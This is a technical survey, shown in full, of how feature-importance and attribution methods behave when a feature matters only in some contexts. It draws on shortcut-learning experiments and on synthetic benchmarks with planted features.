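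In permutation importance, the effects of shuffling don't cancel out for the exact model, because shuffling can only turn right answers into wrong ones, but they can for an imperfect model. Suppose a network cannot tell a 3 from an 8 and answers "odd" for both when the border is bright and "even" when it is dark. It gets every 8 right and every 3 wrong, and its overall accuracy is 90%. Shuffling the borders makes half the 8s wrong and half the 3s right, so accuracy stays at 90% and the border scores zero, even though the network relies on it for every 3 and every 8.

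Partial dependence would show that this network uses the border, because its average output rises from 0.4 with dark borders to 0.6 with bright ones. The mean absolute Shapley value, which is 0.10 for the border, would show this too. A zero permutation score therefore does not prove that a model ignores a feature, unless the model makes no errors. Negative local scores occur in practice. In the Boston test, Casalicchio and colleagues found them for the top-ranked feature in 18 of 166 districts.

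### Averages inside a local score

An explanation of a single prediction may seem immune to these problems, but a Shapley value contains averages of its own. Suppose again that a bright border flips the label of the 3 but not the 8. The average output over all images is then 0.45, and over images with a dark border it is 0.5. For a dark-bordered 1, the border's Shapley value is

φ_B = ½ (0.5 − 0.45) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.025.

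The second term is zero because the border makes no difference once the digit is known to be a 1. The first term is positive because the border comes first in half the orders, when the digit could still be a 3. If 3s were twice as common, the score would double to 0.05, although neither the 1 nor the model's treatment of it would have changed. Under the original rule, the dark border on a 1 scores zero only because the effects on 3s and 8s cancel.

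These small scores also affect the global score, which is the mean over all images. Under the new rule, the border's absolute score is 0.275 on a 3 and 0.025 on every other digit, so the mean is 0.1 × 0.275 + 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.05. The original rule gave the same mean, although the border now matters for half as many images. Images on which the border cannot change the answer contribute 45% of the new mean. Permutation importance correctly falls by half, from 0.10 to 0.05.

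Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove a general result for models that follow different linear formulas in different regions. In their introductory example, the sign of X6 determines whether the model uses X1 and X2 or X3 and X4. On inputs where the model uses X1 and X2, X3 and X4 still usually get nonzero Shapley values, in proportion to how often the model uses them across the data. The distortion is largest in rare contexts. If the model uses X1 and X2 on only 1% of inputs, then on one of those inputs X1 gets 0.505 of its full effect, a(x − E[X]), where a is its coefficient, and X3 gets 0.495 of the effect it would have if the model used it. With equal coefficients and equal distances from the mean, X1 and X3 would look almost equally important.

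Gajewski and colleagues tested this dependence on distant data with three simulated groups of patients. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, then changed the formula for group C and explained the same prediction again. Although the model's behaviour around that patient was the same both times, one feature's Shapley value rose and the other's changed from positive to negative. The same happened when they replaced the neural networks with the exact formulas, so training errors cannot explain these changes.

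Their alternative, VARSHAP, adds small random changes to an input's features and measures how much the variance of the output falls when a feature is held fixed. Its scores for the patient in group A were much more stable. In tests on three real datasets, it had a slightly better average rank than KernelSHAP, a standard way of approximating Shapley values (3.39 against 3.74). It did well on stability and conciseness but did not come first on any of the six measures of faithfulness, which test whether the highlighted features contribute to the prediction.

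Making small changes to the border's brightness would also be a poor test of its importance. The test would correctly show that the border doesn't matter on a 1. But if a network treats all borders above a certain brightness the same, changes that never cross this threshold would suggest that the border doesn't matter on a 3 either, even though it does.

The border's Shapley value of 0.025 makes sense as a measure of what the border reveals about the answer. Someone who sees only a dark border should raise their estimate of "odd" from 0.45 to 0.5, and the Shapley value includes half of that change. But the value is misleading if the question is whether the border could have changed this prediction. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a definition that suits that question. A feature is relevant to a prediction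 if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. The border is irrelevant for a 1, because the digit alone guarantees the answer, but it is relevant for a 3, where the guarantee requires both the digit and the border.

By this standard, the errors can be much larger than 0.025. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a higher score than a relevant one. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) also considers the opposite error, a relevant feature with a Shapley value of zero. These results show that such errors are possible but don't measure how often they occur in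 trained models.

### What the averages measure correctly

Averages are the right measure of how much a model's overall performance depends on a feature. If a faulty scanner gave every image a random border, the exact model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%, a loss equal to the permutation importance of 0.10. Someone deciding whether the scanner is worth repairing needs this figure, because the score of 0.5 for 3s and 8s would overstate the loss in overall accuracy.

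Averaged Shapley values can have an equally clear meaning. *Asymmetric Shapley Values* (2019) computes them for the probability that a model gives to the correct label and averages them with their signs kept. The result is the portion of the model's accuracy attributable to each feature. For the exact model, the border gets 0.05 and the digit 0.45, which add up to the model's advantage over guessing. For the network that confuses 3s with 8s, the border gets zero, because relying on it loses as many right answers as it gains. The border's mean absolute value of 0.10 shows that this network uses the border, but it isn't a share of accuracy. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes using the mean absolute value as a global score as heuristic.

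Different measures can therefore rank features differently without any being wrong. In *MCIR*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) make this point about several measures, including LOCO and a Shapley-based division of the output's variance.

Averages over a whole dataset are also easier to estimate. Amoukou and Brunel note that global measures have well-developed methods of statistical inference, which local attributions lack. In a test set of 10,000 images, a context that occurs in 1% of them contains only 100. With a single shuffle, the estimate of the border's score of 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.05, so values between 0.4 and 0.6 would be unsurprising. An analyst who tried hundreds of possible contexts would also find some that looked important by chance.

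### When the border and the digit are correlated

All the figures so far assume that the border is independent of the digit. Suppose instead that 90% of 3s and 8s have dark borders, while the other digits have dark and bright borders equally often. The rule and the exact model stay the same, so repainting the border still changes the answer for every 3 and 8. But the scores now disagree:

| Measure | Score of the border |
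|---|---|
| Permutation, borders shuffled among all images | 0.087 |
| Permutation, borders shuffled among images of the same digit | 0.036 |
| LOCO (error rate) | 0.020 |

LOCO is low because a model without the border can predict as if the border were dark and be right for 90% of 3s and 8s. Shuffling within each digit, a form of conditional permutation, also gives a low score because most 3s and 8s just get another dark border. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a perfect model and squared error, conditional permutation importance is twice the average variance that remains once all other features are known. Here that variance is 0.018, which is also the LOCO score under squared error.

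Unrestricted shuffling gives a higher score because it creates bright-bordered 3s and 8s more often than they occur in the data. With stronger correlations, it can produce combinations that never occur, such as Borgonovo and colleagues' examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. A model has not been trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. In simulations with two correlated features, *TRIP* (2025) found that unrestricted permutation gave both much higher scores than conditional permutation did, and attributed the difference to the model extrapolating to such cases.

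Conditional permutation avoids most of these impossible cases, but *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that it can substantially understate the importance of correlated features. The border's score of 0.036 is a fair measure of what it adds to the digit in these data, though it poorly reflects how strongly the model responds to the border. Shuffling within each digit also requires knowing that the digit is the feature to hold fixed.

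The conflict is sharpest if no 3 or 8 in the data has a bright border. The labels are then plain parity, and both LOCO and conditional permutation give the border a score of zero. Two networks could be right on every image in the dataset even if one would output "even" for a bright-bordered 3 and "odd" for a bright-bordered 8, while the other's output does not depend on the border at all. Unrestricted permutation would give the border 0.08 in the first network and zero in the second. The higher score reflects a real difference between the networks, but that difference affects their outputs only for 3s and 8s with bright borders.

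## Training experiments on when networks rely on such features

A network trained on the bordered digits could learn the exact rule, but it could also learn plain parity and ignore the border, or learn that a bright border flips the label of every digit. It might also flip a slightly wrong set of digits, for instance by treating a 5 like a 3. The table shows how often five such networks would be right, assuming they recognise every digit.

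| What the network learned | Dark border, any digit | Bright border, 3s and 8s | Bright border, other digits | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignore the border | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| A bright border flips every digit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| A bright border flips 3, 5 and 8 | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 95% |
| A bright border flips only 3 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 95% |

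The last two networks have the same overall accuracy, although one overuses the border and the other underuses it. Dark-bordered images can't distinguish the networks, because all five label them correctly. A tester needs bright borders on every digit, separate results for each digit, and preferably pairs of images that differ only in the border. A network that mistook a 3 for a 4 would correctly call the bright-bordered 3 even, but it would also call the dark-bordered 3 even, showing that the border had no effect.

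If the training set contains all twenty combinations of digit and border, only the exact rule fits every image. Training may still not reach it, because learning to use the border reduces the loss so little. For a network that already recognises the digits, the average reduction would be only 0.2 bits per image, which is the information the border adds to the digit. It would be 0.01 bits if 3s and 8s made up 1% of the images. Another obstacle is that a network can learn plain parity without telling a 3 from a 5, since both are odd. It needs that distinction only for the border rule, and the border doesn't help until the network can make the distinction.

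The problem is worse when the training set lacks some combinations of border and digit. If every bright border in the training set surrounded a 3 or an 8, a network that flipped every bright-bordered digit would make no training errors. Test images that lacked the same combinations would not reveal the mistake.

When several rules fit the data, the architecture can determine which one a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on their stars and moons. It still scored 100% when the shapes appeared in new positions, whereas their first network, which was fully connected, had fallen to chance. The convolutional network averaged its features over all positions before classifying, which probably made location hard to use. Its perfect score doesn't prove that it used shape rather than the number of white pixels.

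### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets in which each example has a label y of −1 or +1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. The predictivity of feature i is

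ρ_i = P(y = sign(z_i)),

so a feature with a predictivity of 0.9 points to the right label nine times in ten. The network never receives the two hidden numbers themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and α_s and α_c set the size of each feature's contribution. Raising α_s relative to α_c makes the shortcut more available without changing how much it reveals about the label. The other way to vary availability is nesting, which passes a feature's contribution through a random network that the trained network must in effect undo.

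Both features are informative, so even an ideal classifier might rely partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured only the excess reliance. They gave each trained network 900 evenly spaced combinations of z_s and z_c and compared how closely its answers followed the sign of each. They then subtracted the same figure for the statistically optimal classifier. The resulting shortcut bias lies between −1 and 1.

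When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data, as did networks with nonlinear activation functions. Without these functions between its layers, a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

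A theorem about a simplified two-layer network supports the result on nonlinearity. The linear version of the network is not biased toward available features. The version with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ increases with its predictivity. The ReLU network can therefore be more sensitive to a large feature than to a more predictive one. The proof assumes a very wide network and little noise, and it replaces the ReLU calculation with a polynomial approximation. The theorem explains the direction of the bias better than its size in any particular network.

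Images gave similar results. When the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset that combines birds with land or water backgrounds. As they made the background more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell sharply, much more than for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those birds.

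The features in these experiments compete to provide the same information, whereas the border provides information that the digit cannot. By the definition above, the border's predictivity is 0.5, no better than noise, although it is perfectly predictive among the 3s. The definition would be useful here only if applied within each digit. The results suggest that a network could easily extract a wide, uniform border, but not that it would learn when to use it.

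A linear network would not avoid the problem either, because it can only add the border's contribution to the digit's, so it cannot flip a 3 and an 8 in opposite directions. Nonlinearity allows a network to learn the exact rule but also makes it prone to shortcuts.

### Planted pixels and backgrounds

A network can learn to rely on a single pixel that reveals a digit's class and ignore the digit itself, as the 2019 experiment showed. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff investigated when this happens. They added one pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that depended on the class, and trained networks on these images. They then tested the networks on digits without the pixel, on the pixel without a digit, and on both together.

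The training sets differed in how much their digits varied. An ordinary MNIST classifier measured how far each image was from the average for its class, and some training sets contained only images close to that average. Networks trained on the full variety of MNIST relied on the pixel and could not classify digits without it. When the training digits were within 5% of the average, the networks relied on the digit instead. They classified ordinary MNIST digits fairly accurately and could no longer classify images from the pixel alone.

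At intermediate levels of variety, the networks classified accurately when both features were present but not when only one was. Wolff and Wolff think these networks had learned an entangled combination of the two. If so, removing either feature would eliminate much of the accuracy, and a removal test would count the same correct answers toward the importance of both.

The same paper found that networks generally rely more on features that cover more pixels, but less on features that vary. The second finding may explain why a network can rely on one added pixel over a whole digit. The pixel was in the same place in every image of a class, while people write the same digit in many ways. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) exploits this reliance on consistent features to protect images from use as training data. It changes one pixel per image, at a position shared by the whole category, and this is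 enough to mislead training.

A more direct test would put a pixel from one class on a digit from another, which none of the three test sets did, because removing a feature may cause errors merely by making the image unfamiliar. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) includes such a test. Its training images show objects from two classes, and 30% of them also contain a short line, red for one class and blue for the other. One test set keeps this pairing and another reverses it, so a network that follows the line will get the reversed images wrong. A network trained on these images could learn a conditional rule, in which the object matters only when there is no line.

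In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) trained networks on images of black digits over photographs. Each digit class has its own set of N photographs, so the background always reveals the label during training, but a larger N gives the network more photographs to memorise. The main test creates a conflict by pairing the same photographs with digits from other classes. Hidayat measured accuracy and the background-follow rate, which is the share of answers that match the background's class instead of the digit's.

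With only a few backgrounds per class, the networks followed the background almost every time. LeNet, a small convolutional network, classified 37.5% of the conflicting images correctly with four backgrounds per class, 71.3% with eight, and above 91% with 32 or more. The background predicted the class perfectly in every training set, so the change must come from how easy the background was to learn, which Hermann and colleagues call its availability. LeNet reached about 94% when trained on digits without backgrounds, so it was able to learn the digits themselves.

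Accuracy on the conflicting images varied widely with the loss function and the network. With eight backgrounds per class, replacing squared-error loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, lowered LeNet's accuracy on these images by 33.1 percentage points. Two larger networks scored only 13.0% and 26.6% with squared error, perhaps because they could memorise more backgrounds. The deeper of the two scored higher, which does not fit a simple rule that depth increases reliance on shortcuts. However, Hidayat excluded runs in which the larger networks failed to learn the original task, and warns against general conclusions about network size.

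Averaging the predictions of eight LeNets trained from different starting points raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4% and reduced the background-follow rate from 26.9% to 16.3%. Averaging could have done this by cancelling the networks' different mistakes, so the results don't show that the individual networks used the background less. With four backgrounds per class, averaging helped much less, raising accuracy from 37.5% to 42.1%.

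### Contextual reliability

The experimenters in all of these studies wanted the network to ignore the planted feature, which would be the wrong aim for the border. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studies features that are right to use in one context and wrong in another. In its example, a self-driving car can observe the speed of a car in the next lane. If the other car slows down to turn left, the self-driving car should not copy it. At a pedestrian crossing, though, the same braking may be the only evidence of a hidden pedestrian.

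A common way to remove shortcuts is to enforce invariance, which means training a model so that its answers don't change with the unwanted feature. Applied to the speed of neighbouring cars, this would make the self-driving car ignore the warning at the crossing. Applied to the border, it would make a network wrong on every bright-bordered 3 and 8. But if the model may use the feature everywhere, it can learn to copy cars that are turning. Ghosal and colleagues therefore judge a model by its worst average loss over all contexts c and subgroups k,

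max over k and c of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | k, c],

where ℓ measures the error of the prediction f(x). Good performance in a common context cannot make up for bad performance in a rare one.

They analyse a simple case with a label y of −1 or +1. One feature, x₁, is equally informative in both contexts. Another, x₂, is very informative in the common context but noisy and reversed in the rare one. For example, let x₁ be y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the common context, let x₂ be y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and in the rare context, −y plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. Their formulas for linear models then give the following accuracies:

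| Model | Common context | Rare context |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores x₂ everywhere | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Uses x₂ everywhere, as training on mostly common cases would produce | 98.7% | 35.5% |
| Uses x₂ only in the common context | 98.7% | 84.1% |

x₂ is not strictly a conditional feature, because it still carries a little reversed information in the rare context, but the example shows that treating a feature the same way everywhere can hurt performance. A nonlinear network could in principle learn to treat x₂ differently in each context. In simulations with a limited number of examples, however, the standard training method and several alternatives did worse than the method that Ghosal and colleagues propose.

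Their method, Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction (ENP), trains two models in sequence. For a small share of the training examples, people mark which features a good model should use. The first model learns from these annotations to predict the relevant features of any input. The second learns the actual task from inputs whose irrelevant features have been deleted or randomised, so it cannot depend on them. For the bordered digits, annotators would mark the border as relevant only on 3s and 8s. The first model would learn to recognise those digits, and the second would train on images in which all other digits had random borders.

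Ghosal and colleagues argue that ENP breaks a circular dependency in ordinary training. A network has to identify the context before it can learn how to use a contextual feature, but identifying the context may reduce the training loss only because the feature works differently there. The bordered digits have the same problem, since separating 3s from 5s does little to reduce the loss until the network uses the border. ENP's annotations give the network a direct training signal for identifying the context.

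They tested ENP in three settings, including a version of Waterbirds in which they blurred and cropped 5% of the birds, so that the background was useful only when the bird was hard to see. Standard training reached 67% accuracy on its worst group. A method that guards against poor results in any group, but had no information about the context, reached 60%. ENP reached 72.8% with annotations on 10% of the images, about the same as the 73% reached by a group-based method that needed the context of every training image.

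In the second setting, a controller learned to drive a simulated car on a slope by imitating an expert. The previous action was usually misleading but was useful where noise hid the car's velocity. Average reward (higher is better) was −194 for a controller that always received the previous action, −170.4 for one that never did, and −139.5 for ENP, which again used annotations on 10% of the data.

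Ghosal and colleagues trained models to predict a self-driving car's path using real driving data from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They measured each model's prediction error after deleting road users that people had labelled irrelevant. The error was 0.817 with standard training. Deleting irrelevant road users during training, but only in the annotated examples, reduced it to 0.801, and ENP reduced it to 0.774. ENP's first stage classified relevance correctly 84.9% of the time.

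The gain on real data is only about 5%, and the test is narrower than the opening example. It shows that the model tolerates the removal of irrelevant cars, but not that it would brake for a hidden pedestrian because a neighbouring car did. The method also depends on annotators knowing which features matter. If they believed that borders are always decoration, they would train the model to ignore borders.

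### Negation and other necessary words

Language has many features of this kind, including negations, which are necessary, unlike a director's name in a film review. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives an example from language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", but "I don't love cats" does not. The paper also gives a visual example, stripes, which can indicate a zebra or a pedestrian crossing depending on what surrounds them.

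According to *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), much of the interest in spurious correlations in language began when researchers noticed that negation strongly predicted contradiction in natural language inference datasets. The paper compares two criteria for deciding whether a model should use a feature. The first is whether the feature alone carries information about the label, which can be measured from the data. The second is whether the label should stay the same when the feature changes, which can't be judged without assumptions about causes. The two criteria disagree about the border.

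Joshi and colleagues show that balancing the training data so that a feature no longer predicts the label is not enough to fix a misleading correlation when the feature is necessary. They trained RoBERTa-large on balanced sets of sentence pairs that either all had a feature or all lacked it, then tested it on the opposite kind. The model did about equally well on both kinds when the feature was a meaningless "!!" at the end of a sentence. But a model trained on pairs whose two sentences had a high overlap in words did poorly on pairs with low overlap.

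Their explanation is that the two groups require different knowledge. When overlap is high, the model may only need to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same thing. When overlap is low, it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. The bordered digits are already balanced in this sense, because the label is independent of the border. Even so, a network trained only on bright-bordered digits would get every dark-bordered 3 and 8 wrong.

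For a synthetic task, Joshi and colleagues generated sequences of ten symbols and labeled a sequence 1 if its first two symbols matched. In a second version, the presence of the symbol 2 reversed the label. They tested how easily a simple classifier could detect the symbol 2 from the trained network's internal representation. The symbol became harder to detect in the first version as its correlation with the label weakened, but in the second version it remained easy to detect even when it was statistically independent of the label.

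This is good evidence that a network can learn to represent a feature that carries no information on its own. But the symbol reversed the label of every sequence, so it is more like one of the two coins than like the border. The task therefore doesn't show whether a network would learn a feature that mattered for only a fifth of the inputs. A network can also represent a feature without using it correctly.

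On real sentence pairs, the pattern was less consistent. Word overlap remained as easy to detect after each of three methods meant to reduce reliance on it. The irrelevant "!!" became much harder to detect after balancing, which lowered its score for ease of detection from 47.6 to 10.2. Of the other two methods, one lowered the score only to 42.9, and the other did not lower it (48.5).

Networks seem to need rare examples to learn when a necessary feature changes its meaning. In one set of experiments, language models kept improving on pairs where word overlap was misleading after their accuracy on ordinary pairs had levelled off. The training data contained only 727 pairs that directly countered the overlap rule. Larger pretrained models made better use of such examples, but could not generalise to the difficult pairs without them. If networks learn the bordered digits in the same way, someone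 who stopped training when overall accuracy levelled off might have a network that had learned little more than parity.

Adding edited examples doesn't always help. One method asks people to change a sentence just enough to change its label, in the hope that the edits reveal the features that matter. Researchers found that this can strengthen a misleading correlation, because people often make the same kind of edit. In one dataset, 52% of the original examples with a negation word were contradictions, compared with 66% of the edited ones.

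### Contests between features in language models

Experiments from 2026 measured which of two features a language model relies on when both predict the label perfectly. In one, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model mostly sorted these by language, not by whether they were code.

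The researchers ran such contests with 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone, lying and sycophancy. They gave each feature a strength score, similar to a chess rating, and used the difference between two scores to predict which feature would win. The predictions were right 92.4% of the time for pairs that had not been used to calculate the scores. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. However, a single score per feature was not always enough to predict the winner. When the training texts paired confident with happy and hedged with sad, the model learned mood, but when the pairings were reversed, it learned confidence.

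The variation most relevant to conditional features adds a third combination to the training data. Suppose the data include English code, labelled as code, as well as English prose and Spanish code. The label now depends on whether the text is code, not on its language. In 69% of contests, this was enough for the model to classify the missing fourth combination by the intended feature. In the other contests, it often failed because the unwanted feature was much stronger. If such a model calls Spanish prose "code" but still gets the three trained combinations right, it has learned that code matters only when the text is in English, although the intended rule has no such condition.

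These results need confirmation. AI agents carried out much of the work, and the researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong. The main experiments also used a small model, although features ranked similarly in several other models.

### From planted features to natural data

When experimenters plant a feature, they know the true rule, and they can vary one property at a time and create combinations that the training data lack. Such experiments show that a network can prefer a less reliable feature or fail to learn when a feature applies, but they don't show how often either happens with natural data.

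Planted features are usually easier to isolate than natural ones. In Hidayat's images, the background always determines the label, while natural correlations are often partial. Changing a word, unlike repainting the border around a digit, may also change the grammar and meaning of the surrounding sentence. Like the two tests of word overlap, a test on photographs could measure more than intended if replacing a background left visible edges or changed the lighting.

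Most of the experiments also concern features that compete to predict the same label. They support the claim that ease of learning affects which features a network uses, but they are only indirect evidence about features that matter only in some contexts. The Waterbirds images with blurred birds are closer to that case, but the experimenters created the context themselves. When nobody planted the feature, as with watermarks in photographs, researchers have to find both the feature and its context by studying the trained model.

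## Tests of attribution methods against planted features

Attributions are the usual tool for finding which features a trained network relies on. For images, they are heatmaps that mark the pixels with high scores. A heatmap of an ordinary photograph is hard to check because nobody knows which pixels it should mark. Researchers therefore build images in which they know which pixels carry information about the label, train a network on them, and check whether the heatmaps mark those pixels. For the bordered digits, a correct heatmap would mark both the digit and the border of a 3 or an 8, but only the digit of a 1.

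### Networks that ignore the planted feature

This design assumes that an accurate network must be using the planted feature. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *AttributionLab*. They planted informative objects in the centre and at the edge of each image, and their network reached 100% accuracy on its training images while using only the objects at the edge. A heatmap that left the centre blank would have described this network correctly but received a lower score for missing planted features.

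The bordered digits pose a milder version of this problem. A network that labels all twenty combinations of digit and border correctly must use the border. But it could read the border's brightness from a single corner, and a heatmap that marked only that corner would then be correct.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. In their main task, each image has patches of several colours on a background that never changes colour, and the network has to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. It recognises colours using the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a whole number x, the expression

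I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such detector from another gives a detector for a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x)).

A colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2) equals 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every patch pixel changes one count by the same amount, so the design determines the correct attribution, including its sign. Pixels of the named colour support the answer, pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and the background has no effect.

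DeepSHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, marked the right patches but gave opposite signs to nearby pixels of similar colours. Such a failure shows that a method is not reliable for every network of this kind, but success would be weaker evidence of reliability, because a trained network may compute its answers in ways that nobody would design. Zhang and colleagues accept that evaluating methods only on designed networks could give biased results, and offer the test as a sanity check.

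One could set the border rule by hand in the same way. Let b be 1 if the border is bright and 0 if it is dark, and let d₃ be 1 if the digit is a 3 and 0 otherwise, with similar variables for the other digits. Then

f = d₁ + d₃ + d₅ + d₇ + d₉ − ReLU(b + d₃ − 1) + ReLU(b + d₈ − 1)

equals 1 for odd and 0 for even. Both ReLU terms stay at zero unless the border is bright and the digit is a 3 or an 8. If a heatmap omitted the border of a bright-bordered 3, the fault would lie with the attribution method, because this network certainly uses the border.

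### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

The simplest attribution for an image is the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each pixel changes. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested it on a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a pattern of straight lines unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or the bottom block, so the pixels in each block are conditional features, informative only when the digit is there.

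The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the line pattern, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image, which confirmed that the networks relied on the digit. However, the gradients highlighted both the block containing the digit and the block containing the line pattern.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The top block matters in half of the images, and its importance leaks into the explanations of images where the digit is at the bottom. To test this, they trained networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradients then marked the digit and not the line pattern. The pattern was as prominent as before, so its appearance alone cannot explain why the gradients had marked it earlier.

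They also proved a theorem for a simplified version of the data. In its simplest form, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and the other nine are zero. The theorem is that some infinitely wide network with one hidden layer separates the classes by the largest possible margin, yet has a gradient of the same size at all five positions where the signal can occur and of zero at the other five. In an experiment, networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

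A simple sum shows how this can happen. The function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ gives the right answer for every input, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, wherever the signal is. The gradient is correct, because adding a signal at an empty position would change the sum. But someone looking at a heatmap for one input usually wants to know where the evidence is in that input. For the sum, multiplying each gradient by the input value would show this, since the empty positions contain zeros. That wouldn't necessarily work for BlockMNIST, where the block without a digit contains lines.

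Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to mislead it, removed most of the leakage. The gradients of networks trained this way marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues leave open why adversarial training has this effect.

If importance leaked in the same way on the bordered digits, a heatmap of a 1 would mark the border because the border matters for 3s and 8s. An auditor could then conclude that the network uses the border for every digit. BlockMNIST does not show how strong this effect would be, because each of its blocks matters in half of the images, while the border matters in only a fifth.

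### XAI-TRIS and combinations of shapes

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted shapes in noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels. In three of the four tasks, each image is a weighted sum,

x = α × shapes + (1 − α) × background,

where a larger α makes the shapes easier to see. In the XOR task, a T and an L appear in every image, always in the same places, and each is either brighter or darker than its surroundings. The label is 0 if both are bright or both are dark, and 1 if one is bright and the other dark. Neither shape reveals the label alone, just as neither coin does in the example of two coin flips.

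In the three other tasks, the label depends on which of the two shapes is present. The shape is added to the background in one task, multiplied with it in another, and moved and rotated at random before being added in the third. The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, or photographs. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. On the XOR task, both networks were at least 99.9% accurate, while the linear model did no better than chance.

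They scored each heatmap in three ways. Precision takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the shapes contain and measures what share of them lie in the shapes. Importance mass accuracy uses the whole heatmap:

IMA = (importance on the shapes) / (importance on the whole image).

The third score is based on the earth mover's distance, the average distance that importance would have to move to match the shapes. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest possible distance, so higher is better for all three scores. In the XOR task, the shapes cover at least an eighth of the image, so a heatmap that spread importance evenly would have an IMA of at least 0.125.

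IMA partly avoids the objection that a network may not use every planted pixel. It penalises importance outside the shapes but not gaps inside them, so a heatmap that marks only part of the shapes can still score 1. If the network used something in the background, though, IMA would wrongly penalise a correct heatmap.

No method was consistently best, and most did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. Nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, which detects edges in the image and ignores the network, on the XOR task with smoothed noise and on the task with moved and rotated shapes. A test like this can easily reward visual prominence. The shapes had sharper edges than the smoothed background, so a heatmap could score well without reflecting anything the network had learned.

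PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate from training data what signal each part of a network responds to, did best on the XOR task. Clark and colleagues explain that these methods tend to learn the complete pattern of both shapes, which is ideal when both always appear in the same places. They did worse when the shapes moved.

The XOR task tests whether a method can find features that matter only in combination, but not whether it can detect when a feature stops mattering. Both shapes matter in every image, so a method could get a perfect score by producing the same heatmap each time. On the bordered digits, an unchanging heatmap would be wrong for either the 1 or the 3.

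### Suppressor variables

Clark and colleagues attribute the poor results on smoothed noise to suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical association with the label but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. In a smoothed background, a pixel just outside the T has similar noise to a pixel inside it. A network can subtract the outside pixel from the inside one to reduce the noise over the T, even though the outside pixel carries no information about the label.

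Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts for age, which makes age a suppressor. In their simplest formula, X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of the label Y. A model can recover Y exactly by adding X₁ and X₂, so it gives both the same weight.

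Suppressors can also improve predictions when they cancel only some of the noise. Suppose the label is −1 or +1, X₁ is the label plus noise, and X₂ is a second noise signal. The two noises each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A model that uses X₁ alone is right 84.1% of the time. The best linear model subtracts 0.8 × X₂ from X₁ and is right 95.2% of the time, although X₂ alone is useless for predicting the label.

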